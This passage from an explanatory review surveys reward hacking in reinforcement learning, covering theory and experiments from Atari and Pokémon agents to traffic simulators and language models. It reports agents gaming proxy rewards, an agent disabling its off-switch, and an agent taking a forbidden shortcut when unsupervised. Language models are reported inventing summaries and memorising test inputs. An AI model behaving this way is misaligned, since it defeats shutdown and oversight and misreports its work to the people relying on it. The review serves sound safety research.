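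Counting visits only partly solves the problem. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) tested several bonuses in a simulated world where half the cells were predictable and half were random. With a bonus of 1/√N, where N is the number of visits to a cell, the agent spent 58.7% of its time in the predictable half late in training, not much more than an even split. The bonus fell equally fast for every cell the agent visited, whether or not there was anything to learn there.

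A machine's unpredictable states may also be dangerous. A skidding cart is harder to predict than one that grips the floor, so a bonus for prediction error could encourage skidding. This can happen even if the floor isn't truly random. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* points out that a poor prediction model, or sensors that miss part of the situation, can cause the same problem.

The same study trained agents on a curiosity bonus alone, and they learned to play many Atari games without any reward from the game. It suggests that seeking novelty often leads towards the goal in environments designed by people. Game designers put new scenery further along the route. In a factory, however, an unfamiliar state can be a fault such as a broken gearbox, because nobody arranges a factory so that every new state is an improvement.

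### The Pokémon agent and the flowers

Peter Whidden ran into the noisy-TV problem while training an agent to play *Pokémon Red*, in which a player explores a large world and may take thousands of actions before achieving anything important. Whidden's first reward was a novelty bonus based on the game's screen. At each step, the program compared the current screen with small stored copies of earlier ones. If none was similar enough, it gave the agent a reward and stored the new screen.

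At first this worked well, and the agent quickly left its starting room and went outdoors. But then it stayed in one part of the first town, where the water and flowers were animated and other characters walked about. Each element changed only a little, but together they kept producing combinations that the program counted as new. Five elements with four positions each, for example, could form 1,024 different pictures (4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4). The agent could collect rewards for these new combinations without going anywhere, whereas the next town was a long walk away.

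Whidden fixed the problem by requiring a larger difference before a screen counted as new, and the agent then explored the rest of the map. This worked in the game because the animations changed the screen less than a new place did. The same fix would be harder to apply to a machine on which an important change, such as the first sign of a leak, affects the sensor readings less than ordinary vibration does.

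Dharna and colleagues say the trap required a reward for novelty, an environment with random animations, and an agent that observed individual pixels. They warn that an agent given a more abstract description of the scene might just find another kind of novelty.

Better exploration can also uncover faults that weaker methods miss. Martin Klissarov and colleagues trained an agent to play NetHack, a dungeon game, with a reward model based on a language model's judgement of progress. One task was to find a character called the Oracle, several levels down. The agent succeeded in 40% of attempts without descending. On the first level, it killed and ate a yellow mold, which made it hallucinate, so nearby monsters kept changing their appearance. When one looked like the Oracle, the program recorded a success. Earlier algorithms had not found this trick, and the researchers suspect their agent found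 it because it explored more thoroughly.

### The humanoid without a height limit

In a standard simulated task, a humanoid robot must move forward as fast as it can, and the run ends if its torso drops below a set height. This termination condition saves computing time and makes learning easier. Without it, a robot might walk well for ten seconds and then thrash on the ground, and the poor rewards from the thrashing would lower the estimated value of the good steps before it.

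Batra and colleagues wanted many different ways of moving, not just the fastest. They described each policy by the share of time that each foot touched the ground:

m = (number of steps with the foot on the ground) / (total number of steps)

The algorithm places each policy on a two-dimensional map according to the share of time each foot is on the ground. It divides the map into cells and looks for the fastest policy in each, which gives it an incentive to fill empty cells. One jumping policy, for example, kept the left foot on the ground 30% of the time and the right foot 22%.

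The team assumed that values near 0 for both feet were impossible, since a robot has to touch the ground to walk. They then removed the height limit to see what would happen. They told Dharna and colleagues that the humanoid immediately fell over and learned to push itself along on its hips, with its torso and hands in the air and its feet almost never touching the ground.

The team was looking for unusual movements and had removed the termination condition deliberately, so this was not reward hacking in the strict sense. But besides saving time, the condition had excluded a family of movements that the rest of the specification allowed. A designer who relaxes such a condition to get longer training runs could remove a safety limit without realizing it. The result doesn't depend on one particular algorithm. An evolutionary search had earlier found that a six-legged robot could travel upside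 down without using its feet.

### From a simulated visit to an accident

A termination condition protects a physical machine only if something can stop the motion in time. When a simulated humanoid's torso falls below the height limit, the program ends the run and puts the humanoid back on its feet. Ending the run at that height does not keep a real robot from hitting the floor.

The number of attempts also affects how much harm exploration causes. Baker and colleagues' agents needed hundreds of millions of runs to discover all their strategies. If the delivery cart trained in a real corridor for only 10,000 runs and hit someone in 1% of them, it would injure 100 people before it finished learning. Its final policy might be perfectly safe, and testing that policy would not reveal the injuries.

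Damage can also build up over many runs. A simulator normally starts each run with an undamaged machine, so an action that causes a little wear has no later consequences for the agent. On hardware, the same action may break a part after a thousand repetitions.

The racing drone and TCV teams finished all exploration in the simulator, so the real machines were not subjected to random exploratory actions. But a policy trained this way still retains what it learned from visiting states that were harmless in the simulator, including behavior that may damage a real machine.

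### Which cases become stories

Dharna and colleagues asked for stories in which AI "acted in a way that surprised its creators", especially if the behaviour might be unsafe. They posted the request on social media and approached researchers who they thought had a suitable story. They conclude that unexpected behaviour is "commonplace in modern AI", but their collection cannot show how common it is because it leaves out agents that behaved as expected. If the 16 new anecdotes came from 200 projects, 8% of projects produced one, but the share would be 0.08% if they came from 20,000, and nobody knows the actual number of projects.

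The collection is stronger evidence about what is possible, because a single well-documented case disproves the claim that an agent could never exploit a certain kind of gap. Even this evidence is limited for safety-critical machines, since only the tokamak and the evolved radio involved physical equipment.

Details of these cases also change as people repeat them. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI September 2026* (2026), by MIRI, an institute that campaigns on the dangers of AI, says the CoastRunners boat collected "powerups", but OpenAI's original post says it knocked over targets. This error is harmless, but a similar one about a coil or a brake could mislead an engineer. MIRI also finds that more capable models hack their rewards in more sophisticated ways, while the evidence on whether they hack them more often is mixed.

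The selection of cases that get reported can hide failures as well as exaggerate them. The StarCraft team had to watch its agents to discover that they were leaving the battle, because the reward curve looked like normal progress. A team that checked only the curve would have missed the failure and had nothing to report. Other teams may notice a problem, fix it and leave it out of their paper, as happened with the coils on TCV.

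## What theory says about incomplete rewards

Case reports cannot show whether a more careful designer would have avoided the problem. Theorems help because they apply to every reward of a given kind, including rewards nobody has tried. Several prove that an incomplete reward almost always leaves an agent some way to score better while doing worse. They give much less information about how often agents find such a way during training, or how much damage follows.

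### Hackable pairs of rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare two reward functions by how they rank policies. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected returns of a policy π under the two rewards. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which:

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Switching from π to π′ then raises one return and lowers the other. The delivery cart's written reward and its designers' true objective form a hackable pair, because doubling the cart's speed to 5 metres per second raises the return under the written reward but lowers it under the true objective.

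An omission doesn't always have this effect. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. If the proxy reward leaves out only the kitchen, any improvement in the proxy score gains the owner at least 1 point from the other two rooms, and neglecting the kitchen loses at most 1, so a higher score never means a worse result. If the proxy leaves out the bedroom as well, the pair of proxy and true rewards becomes hackable. Cleaning only the attic then scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner prefers two clean rooms to one.

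Leaving the kitchen out of the proxy is safe only because the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If it can choose at random, a policy that cleans the attic half the time has an expected proxy score of 0.5, while a policy that always cleans the kitchen scores 0. The owner gets 0.5 from the attic policy and 1 from the kitchen policy. The proxy and the owner's true reward rank the two policies in opposite orders, so this pair of rewards is hackable.

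Skalse and colleagues proved that if an agent may use any policy, including random ones, every pair of rewards is hackable unless one of them is trivial or the two are equivalent. A trivial reward gives every policy the same return, so it is useless for training. Equivalent rewards rank all policies in the same order.

The proof relies on a geometric fact. Let F(s, a) be the number of times a policy is expected to take action a in state s, with later visits discounted. The expected return is then a weighted sum:

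J = Σ R(s, a) F(s, a)

Each policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts, and each reward as a direction in the same space. The return rises steadily as the point moves in that direction. If two rewards point in different directions, some policy changes raise the return under one and lower it under the other. Suppose the cart's proxy gives 1 point per delivery, while the true objective also subtracts 0.1 for every second spent close to a doorway. A policy change that adds one delivery and 20 seconds near doorways raises the proxy return by 1 and lowers the true return by 1.

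Such a step always exists if the agent can make small changes to some policy in every direction. Restricting the agent to policies that score close to the maximum, or to policies with very little randomness, doesn't prevent this, because those policies have small variations too.

If the agent has only a finite list of policies, however, every true objective has at least one useful proxy that differs from it and still isn't hackable. Such a proxy can turn some differences between policies into ties, as leaving out the kitchen did, without reversing any. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original theorem, that the policies' points must not all lie on one line. If they do, a reward can only rank the policies in one order, in the reverse order, or as all equal.

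This exception is of limited use to a designer because it guarantees only that some safe proxy exists, not that the controller's proxy is safe. Removing dangerous actions doesn't usually make the list finite, either. Taking the misused coils on TCV out of the action space ruled out one kind of harm, but the controller could still vary its commands to the other coils continuously.

### Progress bonuses that leave the ranking unchanged

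A poorly designed bonus for partial progress can change which policy is best. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first, they rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not penalize it for driving away. The agent rode around the starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. It earned the bonus on the half of each circle that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the other half.

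Rewarding an agent for progress can lead it to repeat the rewarded steps instead of reaching the goal. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates this with a short route on which the agent loses 1 point for every step and gains 100 for reaching the goal. If the designer adds 3 points for each step forward, an agent that steps forward and then back gains 1 point each time. A hundred repetitions earn as much as the goal, and the agent can continue for as long as the run lasts. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a solution to this problem in 1999.

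Ng and colleagues instead assign every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and pay the agent for the change:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In Klassen's example, which has no discounting, the potential rises by 3 with each step along the route, so an agent that turns round loses the bonus as it retraces its steps.

| Move | Original reward | Bonus for forward steps only | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
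| One step forward | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| One step back | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| Forward and back | −2 | +1 | −2 |

The same cancellation works for any route. Over a run of T steps, the discounted bonuses form a telescoping sum, in which each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

In a long run with discounting, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks towards zero. The bonuses then add up to −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's return shifts by the same amount, so the shaped reward ranks policies in the same order as the original. According to lecture slides from Brown University (2024), the condition is both sufficient and necessary, so without discounting the bonuses around any closed loop must add up to zero. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the result by describing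 every change to a reward that preserves the best policies.

If a run can end, the potential must be zero when it does. Suppose the cart's potential is the distance it has travelled, and a collision ends the run at 90 metres. Unless the potential drops to zero at that moment, the agent keeps 90 points for a failed delivery.

Xing and colleagues' reward for reducing the plasma's vertical error is a potential-based bonus without the factor γ. The omission matters because, with γ, the total discounted reward over a long run would be the same under every policy, and the agent would have nothing to learn. Without γ, the discounted rewards add up to the starting error minus a small penalty for the error at each later step.

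A good potential is an estimate of how much reward the agent can still expect from each state. In a grid where each move had a reward of −1 and worked about 80% of the time, Ng and colleagues set the potential to minus the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8. A square 10 moves away therefore had a potential of −12.5.

Other bonuses can cause trouble even when they are small. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a reward that gives some credit for an intermediate goal, such as reaching a useful place. Suppose a cart gets 100 points per delivery and each delivery takes 1,000 seconds, an average of 0.1 points per second. If the designer also gives it 0.5 points for every second at the loading bay, the cart gets the most reward by never leaving the bay.

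Potential-based shaping preserves the proxy reward's ranking of policies, so it doesn't correct the proxy's omissions. If the cart's original reward leaves out collisions, the shaped reward ranks the fast and slow policies in the same wrong order.

### Tasks that no Markov reward can express

A designer who can state the true objective exactly may still be unable to write a reward for it. A Markov reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proved that some tasks have no Markov reward. One of its examples is an agent on a grid that must always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is.

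A similar problem could arise with delivery carts if the designers don't mind which side a cart uses to pass oncoming carts, as long as it always uses the same one. For "always left" and "always right" to both be optimal, the reward must make both sides optimal choices at every meeting point. A cart that keeps switching sides then scores just as well. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the general rule that if two policies are optimal under a Markov reward, any policy that mixes their choices is optimal too. This also means that no Markov reward can make random behaviour the only optimal policy, so none can require an agent to play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability.

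The cart's designers can avoid the difficulty by choosing a side themselves. They could also include in the state which side was used last, so that the reward can depend on it. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) reports that a simple change to the state resolves a counterexample from Abel and colleagues.

Abel and colleagues also provide an algorithm that finds a suitable Markov reward or reports that none exists. It needs a complete description of the environment and a list of acceptable policies. It calculates how often each acceptable policy, and each policy that differs from one by a single action, visits each state. It then looks for a reward that ranks every acceptable policy above the unacceptable variants. The calculation is efficient for small environments, but an engineer could hardly list every acceptable policy for a task such as controlling a plasma.

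They tested one such reward in a grid containing a goal and a fire, where the agent slipped sideways on 35% of its moves. The acceptable policies were very cautious. Next to the fire, the agent had to choose a direction that could not lead into it and wait for a slip to carry it forward. With the designed reward, the agent quickly learned one of these policies. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and -1 for the fire, it settled on slightly different behaviour. The usual reward penalised the fire but did not specify how much caution the designers wanted.

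Another theorem shows that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. When designers train across many simulators, a reward that expresses the task correctly in one may therefore fail to do so in another, or on the real machine.

### Why training pushes an omitted variable to its limit

A reward is hackable if a harmful change of policy exists, even if training never makes that change. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies where an optimiser ends up if it keeps improving an incomplete proxy. In the paper's model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and prefers more of each. The attributes compete for limited resources, and the proxy includes only some of them.

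Their first theorem states that if the optimiser converges, every attribute the proxy leaves out ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the optimiser could lower it further and use the freed resources to raise the proxy.

They illustrate this with a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and the true objective is the sum of the four. None can fall below zero, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose each starts at 5, for a total of 20. Optimizing a proxy that counts only revenue and engagement raises each of them to about 7.1, so the proxy rises from 10 to 14.1. Diversity and well-being fall to zero, so the true objective drops from 20 to 14.1.

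A second theorem gives the conditions under which the loss has no limit. The unmentioned attribute must be able to fall far enough, and no achievable amount of the other attributes can make up for the drop. Safety limits often meet these conditions, since no number of on-time deliveries compensates for a death.

The argument fails if worsening the omitted variable does not increase the reward. The cart gains time by passing close to a door frame, so training reduces its clearance. But if a wider path took no longer, both paths would earn the same reward, and the clearance would depend on chance and on the details of the algorithm. The coil load on TCV may have been such a variable, as nothing in Riedmiller's account indicates that the strain itself improved the score.

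Another part of the reward can also protect a variable the designer left out, as the crash penalty did for the racing drone's distance from the gate edges. The cart would slow down for corners if skidding made it late. Sometimes a variable is harmless even at its physical limit, as speed would be for a cart whose motor could not exceed a slow walking pace.

### When the true objective rises and then falls

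A proxy may work well for much of training and then stop working. This is a form of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain this in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, using the same geometry of visit counts as Skalse and colleagues.

The points for all possible policies form a solid with flat faces. Training starts inside it, with a more or less random policy, and moves in the direction of the proxy reward. If that direction is less than 90 degrees from the true objective, both improve at first. When the path reaches a face, it continues along the face in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. That direction may be more than 90 degrees from the true objective, in which case the true objective begins to fall.

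For the cart, the inside of the solid corresponds to clumsy driving. Suppose the true objective is the number of deliveries a day minus 2 for each near miss. While the cart is learning to steer, it might go from 20 deliveries a day to 80 while near misses stay at 5, so the true objective rises from 10 to 70. After that, it can save time only by driving closer to people. If it reaches 100 deliveries with 25 near misses, the true objective falls to 50. A designer who watches only the number of deliveries would still see steady progress.

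Karwowski and colleagues tested how often the true return rises and then falls as a proxy reward is optimized. This happened in 19.3% of their experiments, which used random pairs of true and proxy rewards in grids, trees and randomly generated worlds. That figure includes very small falls, and engineers don't choose rewards at random, so it isn't an estimate of the risk on a real machine.

They also derived a rule for stopping in time. The designer first states the largest plausible angle θ between the proxy and the true objective. Training stops as soon as:

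(gain in proxy return) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (steepest possible gain)

Here distance means the change in visit counts. If θ is 30 degrees, sin θ is 0.5, so training stops when the proxy is rising at less than half its steepest possible rate. The path is then more than 60 degrees from the proxy's direction. A true objective 30 degrees from the proxy, on the opposite side from the path, would be more than 90 degrees from the path, so further training could lower it.

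In tests by Karwowski and colleagues, the rule prevented the fall every time. But it also stopped many runs that would have kept improving, and the average loss of reward was between 10% and 44%, depending on the type and size of the environment. They recommend the rule mainly where avoiding a fall is essential.

A machine designer would still have trouble applying the rule. The guarantee holds only if θ is large enough, and someone who has forgotten a limit doesn't know how far the proxy is from the true objective. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expert judgements of the agent's behaviour, but an expert cannot judge a strain that nobody measures. Calculating visit counts for a large system also takes a lot of computation. And the rule only prevents the true objective from getting worse during training, so the policy at the stopping point may still be too dangerous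 to use.

An alternative is to keep training but optimize for the worst case. Karwowski and colleagues derived an objective that maximizes the lowest return over all true rewards within the angle θ. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) similarly trains a policy against a set of plausible rewards instead of a single formula. Each reward in the set must correlate well enough with the true one. This training would not protect a limit that every reward in the set omits.

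In some systems, the true reward may rise and fall in a simpler pattern. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) covers methods in which a single setting controls how strongly a proxy score influences a model's answers. Under broad conditions, the true reward changes direction at most once as this setting increases, so a designer who can measure the true reward could search for one best setting. The paths that Karwowski and colleagues describe can turn at each new face, so the true reward may rise again after it first falls.

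### How large and how likely the harm is

Skalse and colleagues stress that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Under their definition, a pair of rewards is hackable even if they disagree only about policies that training would never find, or by an amount too small to matter. The direction of the disagreement doesn't matter either. A pair is hackable if a dishwashing robot could in principle do something wonderful that its reward ignores, even though that possibility endangers no one.

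Comparing fewer policies can give a more useful answer. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) considers just two, the best policy for the current proxy and a reference policy, and proves that its repaired reward is not hackable for that pair. On a machine, the reference could be the existing conventional controller. Engineers would then know that if the new policy had a higher proxy score than the old controller, its true result was no worse, but they would still not know whether the new policy was safe.

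Another way is to ignore small disagreements. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* does this for errors in a simulator, which cause a problem much like hackability. If a simulator ranks policies differently from the real world, and the agent can vary its policy freely, there are always two policies that the simulator puts in the wrong order. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* then calculates how far ahead an agent can plan before such a reversal exceeds a chosen size ε. With rewards between 0 and 1, the safe horizon is:

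H = ½ [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

Here δ is the simulator's largest error in the probability of any event at the next step, and the agent's horizon is 1/(1 − γ) steps. Suppose the designer can accept a reversal worth one step's maximum reward, so ε is 1. An error of 1% then allows a horizon of 11 steps, while a horizon of 101 steps requires an error of no more than 0.01%. For a controller that sends 10,000 commands a second, as the one on TCV did, 101 steps last about a hundredth of a second.

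The formula describes the worst case, and a particular simulator may do far better. It also assumes a finite number of states and actions, as do the theorems of Skalse, Karwowski, Abel and their colleagues. Currents, speeds and positions vary continuously, so applying any of these results to a real machine requires some approximation.

The likelihood of harm also depends on how extreme the proxy's errors can be. A proxy score can be treated as the true value plus an error. If huge errors are more common than hugely valuable policies, a search for the top score will mostly find policies with huge errors. A simulator bug that lets a robot gain unlimited speed would produce such an error. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) distinguishes several strengths of this effect and cites earlier proofs that it depends on the tails, meaning how common extreme values are.

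In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) accept that most known cases of reward hacking were harmless, but argue that this may not last. They consider agents that pursue a fixed reward that depends only on outcomes, not on how the agent achieves them. In their model, a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about the true objective. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces useful results.

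Their conditions include the assumption that random or simple behaviour is safe. They point out that a humanoid robot with an untrained network will probably just fall over. The assumption does not hold for a heavy cart that accelerates at random.

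## Experiments that vary the reward or the agent

A theorem can prove that an incomplete reward leaves room for harmful behaviour, but an experiment is needed to show whether training leads to that behaviour. In a simulator, researchers can write the true objective as a second formula, hide it from the agent and compare the two scores afterwards. They can also change only the reward or only the agent. Nobody ran that kind of comparison for the strained coils on TCV.

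### A visible reward and a hidden score

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduces nine worlds, each a grid of at most 10 by 10 cells. The agent moves from cell to cell and receives a reward at each step. A separate performance function measures what the designers want, and the agent never sees its value. In five of the worlds, the reward function deliberately differs from the performance function.

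| World | What earns reward | What the hidden score measures | What the agents learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat race | Entering a marked tile in the clockwise direction | Progress around the track | To step back and forth on one tile |
| Tomato garden | Tomatoes that look watered | Tomatoes that are watered | To wear a bucket that makes every tomato look watered |
| Box in the way | Reaching the goal quickly | The same, minus 5 or 10 points if the box ends up against a wall or in a corner | To ignore where the box ends up |
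| Absent supervisor | Reaching the goal quickly, minus 30 points for a shortcut if a supervisor is present | The same, but the shortcut always costs 30 points | To take the shortcut when the supervisor is away |
| Off-switch | Reaching the goal quickly, with a 50% chance of a forced stop on the way | The same, but only in runs without a stop | To disable the switch (one algorithm of two) |

Leike and colleagues trained two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps in each world. They used 20 random seeds and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. Both algorithms earned high rewards and low hidden scores in every world except the off-switch world.

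The boat race is a simplified version of CoastRunners. Stepping back and forth earns the same reward as sailing around the track, which is the intended behaviour, so the reward function favours neither behaviour. Both algorithms settled on stepping back and forth, probably because it is easier to learn.

In the off-switch world, a robot crosses a warehouse corridor where staff often need to stop it. A stopped robot loses a point per step for the rest of the run, so it scores better on average if it first presses a button that disables the switch. A2C learned to press the button, but Rainbow ignored it because Rainbow can learn the best policy even from actions it didn't choose. For this to work, the researchers had to make Rainbow record the action that the stop imposed instead of the one it had proposed. Whether a faulty reward causes harm can therefore depend on the learning algorithm.

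The remaining four worlds have a complete reward, but agents still behaved unsafely. On an island where water destroys the robot, both algorithms learned to reach the goal, but they stepped into the water more than 100 times while learning. The robot could sense its distance from the water, but neither algorithm could use that reading as a constraint. In another world, the researchers moved a bridge over lava by one cell after training. The two algorithms then averaged −72.5 and −78.5 points, although reaching the goal is worth 50.

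Leike and colleagues expected their agents to fail where the reward was wrong, since neither algorithm had any way to account for errors in it. They also discuss whether the test is fair, because an agent that finds the bucket cannot tell from its reward whether it has fooled its own sensors or turned on a sprinkler. The worlds are therefore more useful as a minimum test for new methods than as a source of findings about old ones. Researchers still use them this way. For example, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* includes a tomato garden among its tests.

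### Nine faulty rewards and agents of different ability

Pan and colleagues tested what a faulty reward does as the agent becomes more capable. They used four simulators:

- **Traffic.** The policy sets the acceleration of a few automated cars among simulated human drivers, where a ramp joins a highway or where lanes narrow.
- **Epidemic response.** Each day, the policy tightens, relaxes or keeps social distancing rules for a population modelled on Austin, Texas. It sees test results but not the true number of infections.
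- **Blood glucose.** Every five minutes, the policy chooses an insulin dose for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes.
- **River Raid.** In this Atari game, the policy flies a plane along a river and shoots at enemies.

The team wrote nine faulty proxies, trained policies on them, and scored each policy on the true objective.

| Simulator | Fault in the proxy | Did larger policies do worse on the true objective? | Was the change abrupt? |
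|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for lane changes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Too little weight on health | No | No |
| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| River Raid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
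| River Raid | Penalty for shooting added | No | No |
| Glucose | Health risk replaces cost of treatment | Yes | No |

To vary capability, the team mainly changed the size of the neural networks, by a factor of 100 to 10,000. In five of the nine cases, larger networks scored higher on the proxy and lower on the true objective.

They also tried three other measures of capability, each in one simulator. When they let the policy set a car's acceleration more precisely, the proxy score stayed about the same but the true score fell. More infection testing, which gives the epidemic policy better information, slightly lowered its true score. On River Raid, with a reward that put too little weight on smooth movement, longer training first raised and then lowered the true score. Larger networks had done no harm with that reward, so a designer who had tested only network size would have wrongly judged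 the reward safe.

The count of five depends on how the researchers defined the true objective. In the glucose case, larger policies gave more insulin and reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar. The researchers counted this as a failure because the true objective was the cost to a patient with little money. They priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so avoiding one visit would pay for about 4,200 units. Many patients would still prefer the safer treatment. In the epidemic case, larger policies imposed restrictions earlier and kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. They scored badly only because early restrictions are unpopular.

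### The cars that never merged

The traffic cases are more clearly failures. In one, the true objective was a short average commute with gentle acceleration, and the proxy replaced commuting time with average speed. Small policies let the automated cars join the highway, which slowed the other traffic a little, while larger policies stopped the automated cars on the ramp.

A hypothetical example shows why this earns more reward. Suppose 20 cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp, each with 1,200 metres to travel. If the ramp car merges, all 21 travel at 20 metres per second and take 60 seconds. If it stops, the other 20 travel at 24 metres per second and take 50 seconds, while the stopped car waits for the whole 600-second run.

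| | Average speed | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| The car merges | 20 m/s | 60 s |
| The car stops on the ramp | 22.9 m/s | 76.2 s |

The proxy improves by 14%, but the average travel time gets 27% worse. A stopped car can lower the average speed only by a limited amount, because its speed cannot drop below zero, but its travel time keeps growing. In this example, stopping the car makes the average travel time worse once the car has waited more than 260 seconds.

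Pan and colleagues call such a sudden change in behaviour a phase transition, and they found phase transitions in four of the nine cases. Once the networks reached a certain size, the proxy score jumped and the true score dropped. The task may explain part of the abruptness, since a car either merges or doesn't. A designer who extrapolated from the smaller policies would still have had little warning.

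Checking beforehand whether the proxy correlated with the true objective would not have given much warning either. The team measured this correlation over 30 runs of each policy and found it positive in most cases, including some where the policy gamed the reward. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) later studied this problem using the traffic, epidemic and glucose simulators. Each proxy correlated with the true objective under an ordinary policy, such as a standard model of human driving, but the correlation broke down when they trained a policy on the proxy alone. Human drivers don't stop on ramps to keep other traffic moving, so data about them gives a designer little reason to doubt average speed as a measure.

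Pan and colleagues also tried to detect gamed rewards by comparing a policy's actions with those of a trusted, usually smaller policy. One author had labelled 74 policies as acceptable or problematic. A detector's score was how often it ranked a problematic policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%. One detector reached 88.9% on the lane-change fault but only 45.2% on the epidemic fault. No detector in the main comparison scored above 60% on all five faults tested.

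### What later work found about capability

Later studies have complicated the idea that more capable agents game their rewards more. Most of these studies examine language models, which developers also train by reinforcement learning, using scores from a set of tests or another model.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. In every pair, the trained model gamed its tasks more often, with increases ranging from 32% to 170%. In one task, the model had to summarize an article but the file was empty, and it could score well by inventing a summary in the right format. Some of the increase reflects skill, because the models without this training often couldn't get far enough in the harder tasks to game them. *Proxy Reward Internalization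 and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports visible hacking only in models above a certain size, a threshold like those in the traffic simulator.

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) found the opposite trend. They gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, with visible tests for each feature and hidden tests that combined features. All the models passed nearly all the visible tests. The stronger models did better on the hidden tests, though even the best scored lower on these than on the visible ones. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorized the test inputs. But the gap between visible and hidden scores is an imprecise measure of gaming, since a weak model that builds each feature properly but fails to connect them will also do badly on the hidden tests.

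Other studies found that model size made little difference or helped only in part. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters against a weak automatic grader. The share of newly awarded credit that a panel of other graders rejected rose by about 25 percentage points at every size. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that larger models gamed their rewards less, but the largest model's rate was still 11.9% under the best conditions.

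These results are compatible if greater capability helps an agent both find exploits and do the task properly. Which effect is stronger would then depend on which behaviour scores higher. In the traffic simulator, stopping the car scores higher than merging, so a more capable agent stops it. In the programming tasks, a genuine solution passes every visible test, so cheating can't score any higher, and a more capable agent has less need to cheat.

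Two further experiments support this explanation. *From Rebound to Remedy (2026)* capped the number of correct solutions that could count towards each training update. The lower the cap, the sooner the models went back to hacking. *Hack-Verifiable Environments (2026)* planted loopholes in text-based games and found that most models used them more often as the games got harder. If the same holds for machines, a controller may not use an exploit under easy conditions but start using it when its designers set a harder target.

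Reward hacking may also be easier to anticipate than Pan and colleagues feared. *SimHack (2026)* describes a method that learns how reward hacking develops in reference runs and predicts when it will begin in a new one. Its predictions transferred to other model sizes and learning rates. The method may be less useful for a fault that has never appeared in a reference run.

### Changing the weights in plant control

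Studies of industrial control vary the weight of one term in the reward. In *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026) did this for a heat pump in a simulated house. Their reward subtracted both the energy used and a weight times the number of degrees by which the house was outside its comfort range. They tried 12 weights between 0.02 and 2, with two learning algorithms and five random seeds each.

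At the lowest weights, the best-scoring behaviour was to never turn on the heating. Over a 14-day test, this left the house an average of about 7 degrees outside the range. A conventional optimizer with the same objective also left the heating off at low weights, which shows that the fault was in the formula, not the learning. At the highest weight, all three methods used the same amount of energy to within 2%. Most of the change in energy use came between weights of about 0.05 and 0.4, so a designer who guessed the weight could easily set it too low or too high.

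**Water level in a nuclear plant.** A pressurizer is a tank that keeps a reactor's cooling water under pressure, and its water level has to stay within limits. Seoung and Lee (2026), in *Automated Reward Shaping via Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Pressurizer Level Control*, trained policies to bring the level to 50% by moving two valves. They used the Compact Nuclear Simulator of the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI). With L for the level, the reward at each step was:

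R = (10 if L is within 1 point of 50) − w₁(L − 50)² − w₂ max(0, 50 − L)²

The w₁ term penalizes any distance from the target, and the w₂ term adds a penalty for undershoot, which the researchers treated as the safety violation. They compared four ratios of w₁ to w₂, with the level starting at about 70% or about 30%.

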